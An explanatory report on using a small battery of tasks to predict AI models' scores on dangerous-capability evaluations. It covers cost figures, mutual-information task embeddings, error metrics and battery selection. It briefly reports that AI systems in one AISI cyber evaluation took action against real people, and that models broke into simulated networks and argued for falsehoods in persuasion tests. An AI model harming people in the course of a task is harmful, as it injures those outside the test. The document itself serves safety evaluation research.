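# Choosing a small battery of tasks to predict results on new dangerous-capability evaluations

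## What does it mean to predict a dangerous-capability test from a small battery of tasks?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Companies and government institutes run these tests on new models, most often for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous AI research. The tests are slow and expensive, and new models keep coming out. One proposed shortcut is to run a few well-chosen tasks on a new model, then use the results of many earlier models to estimate its scores on the tests that nobody ran.

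Cyber tests are the easiest to picture. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do against a well-defended company.

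Some biology tests compare a model's answers to open-ended questions with those of PhD-level experts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models reached the expert baseline in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. But a model that answers questions well may not help someone carry out a task, so uplift studies measure this by having people attempt a task with and without the model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose using the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it as the main measure, so a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model's help.

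Tests of autonomous AI research measure whether a system can do the engineering and experiments that go into building better AI. A test might give the system a slow training program and score how much faster the system makes it run. AISI also reports that the most advanced systems could finish, without help, software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour, which is one component of that work.

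Companies have tied promises to results like these. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices meaningful help towards biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to track whether its models significantly help people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. Such concerns can also affect how a company releases a model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more cyber requests and set a stricter limit for accounts that it judged to be higher risk. Governments respond too. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder AISI network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

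### What the tests cost

The usual figure for the cost of running evaluations comes from ordinary benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and none of them tested cybersecurity. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later broke down the leaderboard's costs. One pass through a set of 50 software repairs cost a median of $163, while the most expensive pass through GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web search and reasoning, cost $2,829.

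A single newer benchmark can cost more than those nine together. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports spending $125,606 to run nine models on one set of advanced mathematics tasks, 61.8% of it on failed runs. Almost $30,000 went on 59 tasks that no model solved. Those tasks showed the limit of what the models could do, but they could not separate one model from another. This loss of information when nearly every model scores zero is called a floor effect. All such dollar figures should be treated with some caution, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) found that costs reported on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard differ from standardised estimates by up to 11.7 times.

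Cost figures from 2026 also exist for dangerous-capability tests, at least in cyber. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attack run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Runs on Zero Energy cost more. Help Net Security gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* counts 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies a total cost of very roughly $2,000.

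That is not much money for a government institute. Time, staff and infrastructure are heavier burdens than tokens. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost study of security agents, leaves computing infrastructure, storage and analysts' review time out of its dollar totals. Safety precautions also take time. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI systems in one of them took action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A large uplift study with human subjects can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues note. A battery might spare evaluators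 many reruns of a test they already have. Whether it can also spare them from building a new one depends on what "unseen" means.

### Agents, scores and the missing cell

Evaluators usually test an agent, which is a model together with its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that let it act). The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so each combination counts as a separate agent. A score matrix is a table with one row per agent and one column per test. The example below uses invented scores, in percent.

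| Agent | Coding | Hacking puzzles | Science questions | Web tasks | Network attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 65 | 55 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 75 | 70 | ? |

The target test is network attack, and evaluators want to predict D's score on it without running it. Agents A, B and C are the agent population, whose past results show how the tests relate. Suppose the battery, the small set of tasks that evaluators run on a new agent, consists of two tests, coding and hacking puzzles. A, B and C averaged 20, 40 and 60 on the battery and scored 5, 20 and 35 on the target, so each 20-point increase on the battery went with a 15-point increase on the target. D averaged 80 on the battery, 20 points more than C, so its estimated target score is 35 + 15 = 50. This estimate doesn't use the science and web scores, so the evaluators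 could have left those tests out.

Real agents never fall on a perfect line like this. A more lasting problem is that D is stronger than A, B and C, so we have to extrapolate the line beyond the observed results to estimate D's score. A new frontier agent will often be stronger than the agents already tested, too.

Real matrices also have far more missing scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use, and found scores for only 23.3% of the cells. Developers and leaderboards mostly report popular models on popular benchmarks, so the scores are not missing at random. Each row is a model at one chosen setting, so the matrix is of little use for estimating the effect of scaffolds.

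### Three meanings of "unseen"

Claims to predict "unseen" tests can describe very different situations, depending on how many agents have already taken the test.

Most published results concern a test that is new to one agent but that many others have already taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use "new" in this sense, and kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) also use it this way in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They split 65 models into 55 for training and 10 for testing. Their program was given the training models' answers to every question in every task, including the 112 tasks on which it would predict the test models' scores. It then used a handful of each test model's answers on other tasks to make those predictions, with an average error below 7% after only 16 questions. The tasks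 were all ordinary benchmarks. When many agents have already taken the new test, it counts as similar to another test if the agents that do well on one also do well on the other.

The same calculation is possible for a new test that only a few earlier agents have taken, but the result is too uncertain to be much use. Suppose two tests have an observed correlation of 0.8, where 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no linear relation. If 100 agents took both tests, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.86 for the true correlation. With eight agents the interval is 0.22 to 0.96, and with four it is about −0.70 to nearly 1, so the data can't rule out that agents good at one test are bad at the other. These intervals also assume that the agents are independent, which models from the same developer are not.

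Zero Energy is currently in this state. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three models. The two in the title succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A test unrelated to hacking that ranked the three models at random would put GPT-5.6 Sol last one time in three, and would then look like an excellent predictor of Zero Energy. In practice, such a misleading match is more likely than that, because GPT-5.6 Sol is the oldest of the three and newer models tend to do better on almost everything.

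Finally, there are tests that no agent has taken. Such a test has a blank column in the score matrix, whether every agent would pass it or every agent would fail it. Its similarity to other tests therefore can't be calculated from performance, either by correlation or by mutual information, a more general measure of dependence. Any prediction has to use information from outside the matrix, such as the content of the test or expert judgement. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. One wrong forecast does not discredit every method of forecasting, but no score matrix could have corrected this one, because there were no scores for Zero Energy.

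A battery cannot save evaluators the five months of building a new evaluation or the first runs on a fair number of agents, but it might save them the reruns after that. Evaluators will never have direct results for the worst harms, because nobody can ethically run a real bioweapons project as a test. Researchers use safe proxy tasks instead, and Vaccaro and colleagues want them to show that each proxy predicts results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for dissimilar ones.

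### Whole tests and single questions

Two lines of research aim to reduce the testing needed to evaluate a model. The first shortens a single benchmark. Ndzomga looks for a subset of a benchmark's tasks that can predict the full score, which is the average over all its tasks. Overlap helps this prediction, because a subset with half of the tasks already supplies half of the results in that average. The second line of research predicts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose five whole benchmarks and estimate a model's scores on the rest, so there is no such overlap to help.

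Only the second kind bears directly on whether coding and hacking puzzles can stand in for a network attack. A result such as "half the tasks give the same ranking" is little evidence either way. Krumdick and colleagues combine the two kinds by picking single questions, as one would when shortening a benchmark, and using them to predict other tasks. They need a record of which model got which question right, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos need only the overall scores.

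### How wrong is a prediction?

Suppose the evaluators run the network attack on agent D after all, and D scores 62. The prediction was 50, so the absolute error is 12 points. Over many predictions, some papers report the mean of these errors and others report the median. For errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 10. The median describes the typical error but doesn't reflect the one very large error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's headline error of 4.6 points is a median, while Krumdick and colleagues' figure of under 7% is a mean, so the smaller number doesn't show that its method is better.

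Variance explained, or R², compares the predictions with a lazy alternative, which is to give every agent the average score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true scores from their average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0, the predictions are no better than predicting the average score for every agent, and below 0 they are worse. R² depends on how spread out the agents' scores are. Errors of 5 points give a high R² when scores range from 0 to 100 and a low R² when all the scores lie within 10 points of each other.

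Rank agreement depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between predicted and true ranks. Kendall's τ compares pairs of agents. With no ties, it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. Predictions can rank agents perfectly and still be far from their true scores. If four agents have predicted scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and true scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, both rank measures are 1, but every prediction is 30 points too low and R² is −6.2. Ndzomga found a similar pattern with real agents on Online Mind2Web, an ordinary web-navigation benchmark, where predictions for scaffolds left out of the training data had ρ above 0.90 but R² below zero.

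A safety decision usually depends on whether an agent's score reaches a threshold, so predicting the order of the agents is not enough. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever an agent scores 55 or more on the network attack. The prediction for D was 50, but D scored 62. This is a miss, because the prediction put a dangerous agent below the threshold. A false alarm is a safe agent with a predicted score of 55 or more. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a miss is worse than a false alarm, and they want uplift studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

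The miss rate is the share of dangerous agents that a method predicts are safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe agents that it predicts are dangerous. Both need to be reported because overall accuracy can be misleadingly high when dangerous agents are rare. If 5 agents in 100 are dangerous, a method that labels every agent safe is right about 95 of them but misses all five dangerous ones.

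## How does the performance of many agents show that two tasks are alike?

Real scores are never as neat as those in the invented table of agents A to D, so evaluators need a way to measure task similarity, which is how much they can learn about an agent's result on one task from its result on another. Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues (2023) developed a measure that needs only a record of successes and failures in *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents*. The paper, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2024, is about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They tested the measure on simulated control, navigation and grid-programming problems. None of these problems tested dangerous capabilities or involved a language model, so the method may work for dangerous-capability tests, but the paper's accuracy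 figures don't apply to them.

### Similarity as shared information

Pick an agent at random from the population and let it attempt task A once. The result is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If p is the share of such attempts that succeed, the uncertainty about the result is its entropy:

H(A) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when p is 0.5, because the result is then as hard to guess as a coin toss. It is 0 when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

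Now suppose we also know how the same agent did on task B. Some uncertainty about A remains, and H(A | B) is its average over the two possible results on B. Mahajan and colleagues define the similarity of the two tasks as the drop in uncertainty, which is their mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here is an example with ten agents.

| | Solved B | Failed B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved A | 4 | 1 |
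| Failed A | 1 | 4 |

Five of the ten agents solved A, so H(A) is 1 bit. Four of the five agents that solved B also solved A, as did one of the five that failed B. The entropy of A is 0.72 bits in both groups, since p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 give the same value. Learning the result on B therefore cuts the uncertainty about A from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, which means the two tasks share about 0.28 bits of information.

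Ten agents are too few to trust that number. If the tasks were unrelated and five agents solved each of them, chance alone would produce 0.28 bits or more about one time in five. Mahajan and colleagues used between about 25 and about 135 agents, depending on the environment, and took 100 samples from each agent to estimate the similarity of a pair. With 100 agents, that is 10,000 attempts at each task. A simulator can run that many cheaply, but 10,000 long cyberattack runs with Claude Opus would cost about $850,000 per task, at the roughly $85 per run that AISI reported. Repeating attempts also has limited value, because it reduces the effect of luck on each agent's results but doesn't add agents.

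Mutual information has the odd property of ignoring whether two tasks are positively or negatively related. Suppose the counts in the table were reversed, so that one agent solved both tasks, one solved neither, four solved only A and four solved only B. Success on B would then suggest failure on A, but the two entropies would still be 0.72 bits and the tasks would still share 0.28 bits.

A task that every agent fails, or that every agent solves, has zero entropy, so it shares zero bits with every other task, even one that needs exactly the same skill. Tasks close to these extremes can share only a little, because two tasks can't share more bits than the entropy of either one. Suppose the same single agent in 100 solves two tasks and the other 99 fail both. The results are identical, yet the tasks share only 0.08 bits, less than a third of the value in the ten-agent example, where two of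 the ten agents got different results on the two tasks. Dividing by H(A) would correct this, giving the identical pair 100% and the ten-agent pair 28%, but Mahajan and colleagues use the raw value. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are very hard when they are new, so a low raw value for them is weak evidence that the skills differ.

Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether success or failure on one task is the better guide to the other. This matters for precursor evaluations, which test an easier or component skill to give early warning. Suppose A is a component of B, and of ten agents, two solve both, three solve only A and five solve neither. An agent that fails A also fails B, but an agent that solves A has only a two-in-five chance of solving B. A therefore works well for ruling B out and poorly for ruling it in. Evaluators can see this from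 the table of results but not from the mutual information of 0.24 bits.

Finally, the agents have to differ in how likely they are to solve the tasks. If every agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each of two tasks, each task would have a full bit of entropy, but an agent's result on one would not help predict its result on the other. The tasks' mutual information would be zero even if they were identical.

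### What correlation keeps

Pearson correlation, the more familiar measure, shows whether the relation is positive or negative. For yes-or-no results with five successes on each task, it is (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / (5 × 5) = 0.6 in the first table and −0.6 in the reversed one. When each task has only two possible results, as in Mahajan and colleagues' data, zero correlation also means zero mutual information, so mutual information can't detect any relation that correlation would miss.

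When scores are graded, mutual information can reveal a relation between two tasks that correlation misses. Suppose that on a test of harmful assistance, weak agents score low because they can't do the work, middling agents score high, and the strongest score low because they refuse. The test's correlation with a general ability test could be near zero even though ability would predict the score well. Detecting such a curve without assuming its shape takes a lot of agents, so most work on language models assumes straight-line relations. If the scores also follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), the mutual information in bits is I = −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 both give 0.32 bits, so mutual information doesn't show whether the relation is positive or negative. Smola (2026) points out in *Submodular Benchmark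 Selection* that, even under the Gaussian assumption, choosing benchmarks for the information they carry is not the same as choosing them to reduce prediction error.

Scores on a dangerous-capability test can be negatively correlated with general capability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion and manipulation on the same 15 language models. In one of them, False Claim, the model has to convince another language model of something false. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.57 with a measure of general capability. The more capable models scored lower because they more often refused the task or corrected the false claim instead of defending it, not because they were worse at persuading. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers, but when it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded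 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

Mutual information shows that general capability helps predict False Claim scores, but not in which direction, so an evaluator who had only that measure could easily and wrongly assume that more capable models score higher. The correlation gives the right direction, but it reflects both ability and willingness. If someone removed the model's tendency to refuse, a prediction based on that correlation would be in the wrong direction.

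### A map of tasks

Mahajan and colleagues don't use the mutual information values directly to make predictions. They train a neural network to turn each task into an embedding, a short list of numbers that places the task at a point in space. Training uses triplets. The program draws three tasks at random and estimates how much information the first shares with the second and with the third. Suppose it shares more with the second. The embeddings E₁, E₂ and E₃ should then agree, in the sense that the inner product of E₁ and E₂ (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results) should be larger than that of E₁ and E₃. The penalty for getting this wrong is

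log(1 + exp(⟨E₁, E₃⟩ − ⟨E₁, E₂⟩))

If ⟨E₁, E₂⟩ is 2 and ⟨E₁, E₃⟩ is 0.5, the order is right and the penalty is 0.20. If the two values are swapped, the penalty is 1.70. The program adjusts the network to lower the penalty and repeats this with other triplets, 5,000 of them in most environments. The calculation uses only the order of the two similarities, so a gap of 0.01 bits between them counts as much as a gap of 0.5 bits.

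The length of an embedding, its norm, encodes difficulty. The program also draws pairs of tasks and adds a penalty, with a weight of 0.4, whenever the task that more agents solve has the longer embedding. Easy tasks therefore end up near the origin and hard tasks further out. When Mahajan and colleagues left this penalty out, the embeddings were nearly equal in length and no longer reflected how many keys a task required.

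The network's input is a description of the task. In MultiKeyNav, for example, a task is seven values that give the agent's starting position, the keys it already holds and the type of door. After training, the network can therefore place a task on the map even if no agent has attempted it. Mahajan and colleagues trained a network on 59,007 tasks from the grid-programming environment Karel, and the map looked consistent on 14,681 others. This does not solve the problem of the blank column in the score matrix, because those tasks all come from one environment and have the same kind of description, whereas a new simulated company network and a set of hacking puzzles have no common format.

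To check the maps, they grouped the tasks by intuition and calculated silhouette scores. The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when tasks tend to lie nearer to another group than to their own. They compared their network with an untrained one and with a predictive network, which learns its embeddings by forecasting what happens next in the simulation.

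| Environment | What the agent does | Agents | Population-based | Predictive | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKeyNav | Collects keys along a line and opens a door | 100 | 0.753 | −0.037 | 0.036 |
| CartPoleVar | Balances a pole on a cart for 200 steps | 95 | 0.325 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| PointMass | Steers a mass through a gate | about 25 | 0.380 | −0.010 | 0.104 |
| BasicKarel | Rearranges markers on a 4×4 grid | about 55 | 0.811 | −0.002 | −0.058 |

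The population-based maps score best in every row, though silhouette scores of 0.325 and 0.380 mean the groups are only loosely separated. The predictive network does reasonably well only on the cart, where a change in the force affects every step of a task. In the other environments, tasks differ at a few decisive moments, such as when the agent needs a particular key, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect this is why the predictive network misses the difference. They show the map for Karel, where about 135 agents wrote short programs with loops and conditionals, but give no silhouette score for it.

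### Predicting a new task from a quiz

The quiz is their version of a battery. An agent attempts between 1 and 20 tasks, and the method predicts whether it will succeed on one more. Each quiz task s gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new task t on the map:

weight(s) = exp(−β × squared distance from s to t)

The method then takes the weighted average of the quiz results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and predicts success if the average is above 0.5. Mahajan and colleagues set β to 1,000, so only close neighbours count. Suppose a quiz has three tasks, at squared distances of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.004, and the agent solved only the nearest. The weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 0.61 and the method predicts success, even though the agent failed two of the three tasks.

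This rule copies an agent's results from nearby tasks, so it relies on nearby tasks being positively related. The similarity measure doesn't guarantee this. Two tasks that call for opposite habits could share a lot of information and so be placed close together, which would make the rule's predictions consistently wrong.

Mahajan and colleagues tried the quiz in MultiKeyNav and CartPoleVar, with 5,000 test examples for each quiz size. They compared it with these alternatives:

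- guessing at random
- ignoring the task, and predicting success if the agent solves more than half of all tasks
- ignoring the agent, and predicting success if more than half of attempts across the population solve the task
- using the predictive network's map instead of their own
- an oracle, which knows the agent's true chance of success on the new task and predicts success if it is above 50%

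The oracle is the upper limit, but it still makes mistakes, because an agent that solves a task 70% of the time will fail it 30% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers, and they describe their method as competitive with the oracle in both environments.

That is a good result under easy conditions. They drew every quiz at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much a careful choice of tasks would add. They also drew the new task from the same environment as the quiz. MultiKeyNav has only nine kinds of task when sorted by which keys the agent still has to fetch, so a random quiz of 20 will often include a near copy of the new one. A battery of coding and hacking tests contains no near copy of a 32-step network attack.

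### The population is half of the measurement

Every number so far depends on which agents took the tasks. Mahajan and colleagues built their populations by saving a copy of the agent at the start of training and again each time its average performance on a set of check tasks had risen by a fixed amount, usually one percentage point. Copies from a single training run differ mainly in how far training had progressed, so the researchers also gave some agents specific gaps in ability. They disabled certain actions in MultiKeyNav and BasicKarel. In the other environments, they trained some agents on only part of the tasks, such as gates on one side of the room or programs without loops.

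In MultiKeyNav, some agents could not pick up one particular key and some could not pick up any. An agent that can't pick up key A fails exactly the tasks that require key A, and these failures set those tasks apart from the rest. With the full population of agents, the map showed a separate cluster for each set of keys.

Mahajan and colleagues then made a new map of the same tasks from a population in which no agent could pick up any key. The separate clusters merged into two, one for tasks that need keys and one for tasks that need only navigation. Every agent failed every task that needed a key, so those tasks had zero entropy, and no amount of data from this population could have distinguished a door that needs keys A and B from one that needs C and D. Similarity therefore depends on the population as well as the tasks. If no model in a population can yet do two dangerous things, the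 score matrix cannot show whether the two things need the same skill.

Adding weak agents can also cause the opposite error, making unrelated tasks look alike. Suppose that of eight strong agents, two solve both tasks, two solve only A, two solve only B and two solve neither. The correlation and the mutual information are then both zero. Adding eight weak agents that fail both tasks raises the correlation to 0.33 and the mutual information to 0.07 bits. All of that similarity comes from the difference between strong and weak agents. The same thing happens when a population of language models ranges from small, old ones to large, new ones. Most scores then rise and fall together with a single dimension of overall ability, called the general factor, so almost any test will seem to predict any other.

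The persuasion tests suggest that this matters for dangerous capabilities. Eight of the nine tests gave stable results, and among those eight Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25. The average was 0.35 among the ten mostly smaller and older models that they ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most of the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but their rankings of the rest differed. With only five models, though, the rank correlation between two unrelated tests has a standard error of about 0.5, and averaging over 28 pairs of tests helps less than it would if the pairs were independent, because every pair involves the same five models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) recommends using at least ten models to measure agreement between benchmarks.

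The agents in the population should resemble the one whose score evaluators want to predict. For a new frontier agent, that means using only the strongest earlier agents, and there are never many of those. Including older and weaker agents makes the estimates more precise, but much of what those estimates measure is the gap between old and new agents.

Mahajan and colleagues checked whether their maps still worked for a different set of agents. For MultiKeyNav, they created the new agents through biased training instead of disabling actions, and for CartPoleVar, they used another training algorithm. The quiz predictions remained competitive with the oracle, which suggests that the maps can still work for agents trained differently on the same tasks. However, they did not test agents much stronger than any in the original population, which is the case that matters most to a safety evaluator.

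### Judging similarity from content

Tasks can also be compared by their content, before any agent has taken them. Two tests that both involve breaking into computers, for example, ought to be alike. Mahajan and colleagues tested two simple methods of this kind, one comparing task descriptions and the other comparing the sequences of actions an expert would take. Given a reference task and ten options, each method had to pick the option most similar to the reference. The population-based map picked better than both, and about as well as mutual information calculated directly from a random half of the population. But the correct answer was defined as the option with the highest mutual information with the reference. The experiment shows that similarity in content doesn't always match similarity in performance, and it can't show which is the better guide to a new test.

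Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. These are ordinary capability and safety benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, and for refusal, bias and safety detection the correlations were often near zero or negative. A shared answer format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with a regression coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138. When the researchers defined format only by whether a language model graded the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher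 correlation.

One of their cases shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading. BBQ consists of questions about ambiguous social situations, and its accuracy score is supposed to measure bias. On some questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model that picks one of the people anyway may be prejudiced or may just be reasoning badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Similarly, quizzes on virology and chemistry could rank models alike because both are multiple-choice, and neither ranking would necessarily match that of a test in which the model helps someone in a laboratory.

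Sorting benchmarks by subject doesn't do much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different ones. A shared subject is unlikely to make two tests less alike, and Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on few observations and depend on the range of models that took each benchmark. The general factor probably accounts for most of both correlations.

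The content of tasks is still somewhat useful, however. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that models' results on different questions in a benchmark are correlated, partly because the questions are similar in meaning. Another reason is that language models share points of failure, which nobody could find by reading the questions alone.

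*Scales++* (2025) makes the strongest case for selecting questions by their content. It uses their intrinsic properties, and argues that selecting by past performance assumes that future models will fail where their predecessors did. The ablation with the keys supports that objection, because an agent that could pick up keys would not have fit any of the patterns in a population that couldn't. The method predicted full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, with an average error of 3.2% using 0.25% of the questions. But those questions came from the same benchmarks whose scores it predicted. Predicting performance on a network attack from coding problems would be much harder, because the content of one test would have to reveal how agents will do on a different one.

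## Which tasks should go into the battery?

Suppose evaluators have a score matrix for many tests and can afford to run k of them on each new agent. They want the k tests that predict the rest with the smallest error. If S is the battery, the problem is to choose S so as to minimise

the sum, over every test j outside S, of (true score on j − score predicted from S)²

Evaluators don't know the new agent's true scores, so they have to choose the battery S using earlier agents. If only one target test matters, the sum over target tests has a single term. Nearly all the evidence on how to choose comes from ordinary benchmarks and video games. The closest test to a dangerous-capability evaluation in that evidence is a quiz on biology knowledge relevant to bioweapons.

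### The second test should add something new

It helps to standardise the scores first, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 is then one standard deviation above average. Here are invented correlations between three tests and a target.

| | A | B | C | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |

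A single test explains the square of its correlation with the target, so A explains 64% of the variance, B 56% and C 25%. An evaluator who simply took the two best predictors would run A and B. For two tests with target correlations r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, the variance explained is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Together, A and B explain 0.0625 / 0.0975, or 64.1%, of the variance in the target's scores. B almost repeats A, so running it adds only 0.1 percentage points. A and C explain 0.73 / 0.96, or 76.0%, because most of what C measures is missing from A, even though C is the weakest predictor of the three. Running all three tests would explain 76.2%. If the target's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction error is 12 points with A alone and 9.8 points with A and C.

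Smola measured the effect of the same mistake on real scores from 263 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The five benchmarks with the highest average correlation to all the others, chosen without checking whether they repeated each other, explained 68.7% of the variance in the remaining scores. Five random benchmarks explained 74.4%, and benchmarks chosen by a method that accounts for overlap explained 76.7%.

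### Searching without trying everything

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix has 133 benchmarks, so there are about 321 million possible batteries of five and about 340 trillion of ten. A computer can check every battery only when there are few benchmarks to choose from or the battery is small.

Greedy selection starts with the best single test, then repeatedly adds the test that most reduces the error given those already chosen, until the battery has k tests. Choosing five of 133 benchmarks this way takes 655 comparisons. In the example above, it would choose A and then C. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also choose their five benchmarks greedily.

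Greedy selection can miss the best battery because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose a hacking test X measures skill and willingness to comply in equal parts, a refusal test W measures only willingness, and the two traits are unrelated. If the target depends only on skill, W has no correlation with it and looks useless. But subtracting W from X leaves only skill, so together they explain 100% of the variance in the target. Suppose also that a test Y measures skill with some noise and explains 56%, slightly more than the 50% that X explains alone. When choosing two tests, greedy selection picks Y, then X, which together explain 70%.

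Greedy selection seems to work well on real scores. Smola compared it with a search of every possible set of three benchmarks on four matrices, and on average the greedy sets reached at least 97.7% of the best possible value. He recommends a rule called facility location, which scores a battery by how strongly each benchmark correlates with its single best stand-in in the battery. For this rule, greedy selection provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. The choices are also easy to check, because you can see which selected benchmark stands in for each unselected one. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 of the unselected subjects and "miscellaneous" for another 21.

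Clustering sorts similar tasks into groups and picks the task nearest the centre of each. To estimate the full score, evaluators weight each chosen task by the size of its group. If three groups contain 50, 30 and 20 tasks, and an agent solves the tasks chosen from the first and third, its predicted score is 70%. Tasks can be grouped by past results or by content. *Scales++* has a language model rate every question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning, and then clusters the ratings. This avoids having to run many models on every question first. tinyBenchmarks, which groups questions by past results, used the answers of 319 models, far more than are likely to be run on a long cyberattack test.

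Randomised search draws thousands of random batteries, checks how well each would have predicted the scores of earlier agents, and keeps the best. It can find combinations that greedy selection misses, but the best of 5,000 random batteries scores well partly by luck.

If the correlations are poorly estimated, any search can choose tasks that look predictive only by chance. One of Smola's matrices, an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, had 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with two-thirds of the cells empty. Based on the estimated correlations, five greedily chosen benchmarks should have predicted the others with an R² of 0.756. On new models the R² was −0.085, worse than predicting the average every time. On MMLU, with complete scores from 5,452 models, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. A matrix of dangerous-capability results would have few agents and many gaps,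 so it would be much more like the first matrix.

### An early study of language models

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tried both predicting scores and selecting tasks on BIG-bench, a large collection of ordinary language tasks contributed by researchers. They gathered 56,143 results covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Each record listed the model family, number of parameters, task, number of worked examples in the prompt and score. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other four, without showing it what the task involved.

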